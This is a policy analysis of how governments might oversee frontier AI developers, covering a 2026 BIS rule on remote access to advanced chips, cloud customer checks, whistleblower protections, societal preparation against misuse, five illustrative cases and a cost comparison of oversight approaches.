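For several years, export rules barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips but apparently allowed them to rent the chips in other countries, and data centres were built in Southeast Asia to serve them (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent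 is in China or any other country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it roughly 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same number. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 750 of them would take about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule is therefore strict enough to hinder small training runs as well as large ones, unless the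 customer can rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected data centres.

The rule affects many companies that will never train a dangerous model. Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips because someone might pass the chips on, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports. Data centres that already provide more than the limit to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does exempt the kind of recommendation systems that online shops use.

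Lawyers have also questioned whether BIS has the authority to do this, and a court may have to decide. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS now treats the control as a logical extension of its earlier ones, and its announcement (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

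Chip controls also depend on the government's willingness to refuse licences. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, 75,000 of them for Alibaba, although none had shipped by then. Controls also don't remove chips bought before they began, such as those bought by High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent. But chips wear out and newer ones are much faster, so a stockpile loses value every year. Chip controls are better at slowing a developer down than at stopping it.

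### Customer checks by cloud providers

Data centre operators know who pays them, even if governments do not. Under the November rule, exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before delivering the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Similar checks on all customers could reveal developers that rent chips from data centres, as Anthropic did.

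A developer can hide behind a front company, and the Megaspeed inquiry shows how long it can take to establish who is behind one. The rule partly addresses this by treating missing information as a warning sign, so a front company has to invent convincing owners instead of just concealing the real ones. Suppliers can also check the chips rather than the customer, and Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

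These checks also select customers by nationality, so they don't help find a careless developer in California. They show who is renting the chips but not what for, and a provider that read its customers' code to find out would lose most of its customers. A government could ask providers to report any customer, of any nationality, that rented enough chips for a very large training run. It would then learn about most honest developers months before they finished training, though customers would lose some commercial privacy. Developers that own their data centres would still not be covered.

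### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger can identify a developer that nobody was watching. But legislators have applied the same tests to new whistleblower protections as to the rest of the law. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only staff who deal with critical safety risks at developers above 10²⁶ operations. Employees elsewhere have to rely on general laws, which mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, so they may have no protection if the conduct is dangerous but legal. Utah's HB 286, which its sponsor plans to reintroduce, would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it used the same compute test.

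Legislators could easily extend whistleblower protections beyond large developers. These protections place almost no burden on a harmless company until somebody makes a report, so there is much less reason to limit them to large developers than to limit audits.

Employers worry that staff will reveal trade secrets or make false accusations. A law can reduce the risk to trade secrets by protecting reports to a regulator but not to the press, and the risk of false accusations by protecting only people who have reasonable grounds for what they report. Neither step helps people who are afraid of the government itself. Scientists in a secret state project cannot rely on that state's courts, so the useful protection for them is asylum abroad, which Vladimir Pasechnik needed when he exposed Biopreparat.

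### Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Bernardi and colleagues propose that society prepare for AI capabilities as well as trying to control developers. They say people can avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it, or remedy the damage. To limit harm from hacking, software companies might install security updates automatically, so that attackers have less time to exploit the flaws that a published fix reveals. Banks could use AI to find their own security weaknesses before attackers do, and hospitals could keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. None of these measures requires knowing who trained the model or who is using it.

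The cost falls on all potential victims instead of the developer. For example, a hospital has to pay for backups because a company it has never heard of published a model.

The more serious objection is that defence may be impossible for some threats. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to weaponise than to defend against. The team prefers an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more hopeful, at least about infrastructure. They think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they expect frontier models to be among the best tools for protecting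 it.

Each side is more persuasive about its own example. A software company can fix a flaw for millions of users in a day, and the best defenders usually have stronger models than attackers, since open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by about half a year. A new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, even when everything goes well. Preparation is therefore a reasonable main strategy against hacking, but only a supplement against biological weapons.

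### Five cases

The table applies the three kinds of measure to five cases. The company without revenue is a hypothetical American company that has raised $3 billion from investors and is using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model it does not plan to release. The group that modifies an open-weight model is small and spends a few thousand dollars on compute.

| Case | Measures that name the developer | Measures that set a test | Measures that need no knowledge of the developer |
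|---|---|---|---|
| xAI in 2023 | Missing from both White House rounds; signed in Seoul in May 2024, nine months before Grok 3 | None in force; the 10²⁶ test would have applied once it began training Grok 3 | Chip controls did not apply to an American company; checks by a cloud provider could have found any chips it rented |
| DeepSeek in January 2025 | None; not a signatory and not on the Entity List | None; its base model was below both compute thresholds | Chip controls from October 2022, after its parent had built its first large cluster; limits on renting from November 2026 |
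| Well-funded company without revenue | Only if invited and willing | California's basic duties from the start of training, but the heavier ones only after a year with over $500 million in revenue; Ball and Ramakrishnan's test once it plans to spend $1 billion in a year | Whistleblower protection from the start of training; cloud checks if it rents its chips |
| Group modifying an open-weight model | None | None | Preparation by society, if it comes before the attack |
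| Undeclared state project | The Entity List, but only for suppliers that investigators have identified | None in practice, because the laws rely on developers to report themselves | Chip controls from its first foreign purchase; defectors; preparation by society |

The first White House agreement left out xAI, whose founding team Elon Musk had introduced on 12 July 2023, nine days before the seven companies made their commitments on 21 July. The organisers could have invited xAI if they had read the press reports about it in April, and they still had not included it when they added eight more companies in September. A spending test would have covered xAI in 2024, when it opened its Colossus data centre with about 100,000 chips. At $40,000 each, those chips would have cost around $4 billion.

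The compute thresholds were too high to cover DeepSeek. Training V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from DeepSeek's published figures. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The EU can now designate such a model for its abilities, but only after somebody has noticed them. Chip controls did apply to DeepSeek and probably made its work harder, but it still came close to the leaders.

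California would regulate the company without revenue much more lightly than its model might warrant. The company would have to report critical safety incidents, and the law would protect some of its employees if they warned the state. But it would not have to write a safety framework or tell the state how it assessed the risks of using the model internally, which are the most important risks for this company. It also would not have to publish a report on the model, since it does not plan to release it. The EU's rules would not apply until the company offered the model in Europe.

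The group with the open-weight model falls outside every test, by design. California counts only the compute that a developer has used itself, not what the original developer used. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.7 million in chip rental. The group would stay well below it, because fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards usually costs far less.

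An undeclared state project is the opposite case. It needs so much equipment that chip controls may hinder it before anyone knows it exists, and satellites or power records may later show where it is. But laws that use a test to decide whom they cover will not reach it, because a government that hides a project will not report it, and the EU AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

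### Coverage and burden

The table shows why governments cannot rely on one kind of measure. A few named companies can agree quickly and, if they wish, in detail. The six signatories of the 2026 accord know one another and plan to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would be much harder for dozens of companies that don't. However, an agreement covers only companies already noticed, so it will tend to miss entrants like xAI in 2023. A wide test can catch an entrant automatically, but it also catches many harmless companies, and their number will grow as computing gets cheaper. If the compute that a dollar buys grows 30% a year, the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $50 million in four years instead of $140 million.

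Suppose 60 companies meet a broad test and 5 of them will turn out to be dangerous. Suppose also that full oversight, with audits and inspections, costs a company $10 million a year, and a simple duty to report costs $200,000. The government could choose one of three approaches.

| Approach | Dangerous developers under full oversight | Dangerous developers the government at least hears from | Yearly cost |
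|---|---|---|---|
| Full oversight of 6 named companies, 3 of them dangerous | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $60 million |
| Full oversight of all 60 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $600 million |
| Full oversight of the 6, reports from the other 54 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | About $71 million |

Full oversight of everyone costs ten times as much as oversight of the six, and $550 million of it falls on the 55 harmless companies. Overseeing only the six and requiring the others to report adds only about $11 million to the cost of overseeing the six. The government then learns that the two developers missing from the six exist, and can move them into the stricter group if their reports are worrying. California's law has roughly this structure, with light duties for all frontier developers and heavier ones for some.

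The arrangement works only if the rule for moving a company into the stricter group tracks danger reasonably closely, and the revenue test tracks it poorly. Legislators could apply the heavier duties to companies with either more than $500 million in revenue or more than $1 billion in AI spending. That would cover the company without revenue in the year it planned to spend the billion, and it would add few harmless companies, because few of them spend that much on AI.

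No such adjustment would cover the group with the open-weight model. A law that covered it would have to cover everyone who modifies a model. If 100,000 groups did so in a year and ten of them meant harm, 99.99% of the groups covered would be harmless. For developers and users that small, the government would do better to spend its money protecting the likely targets.
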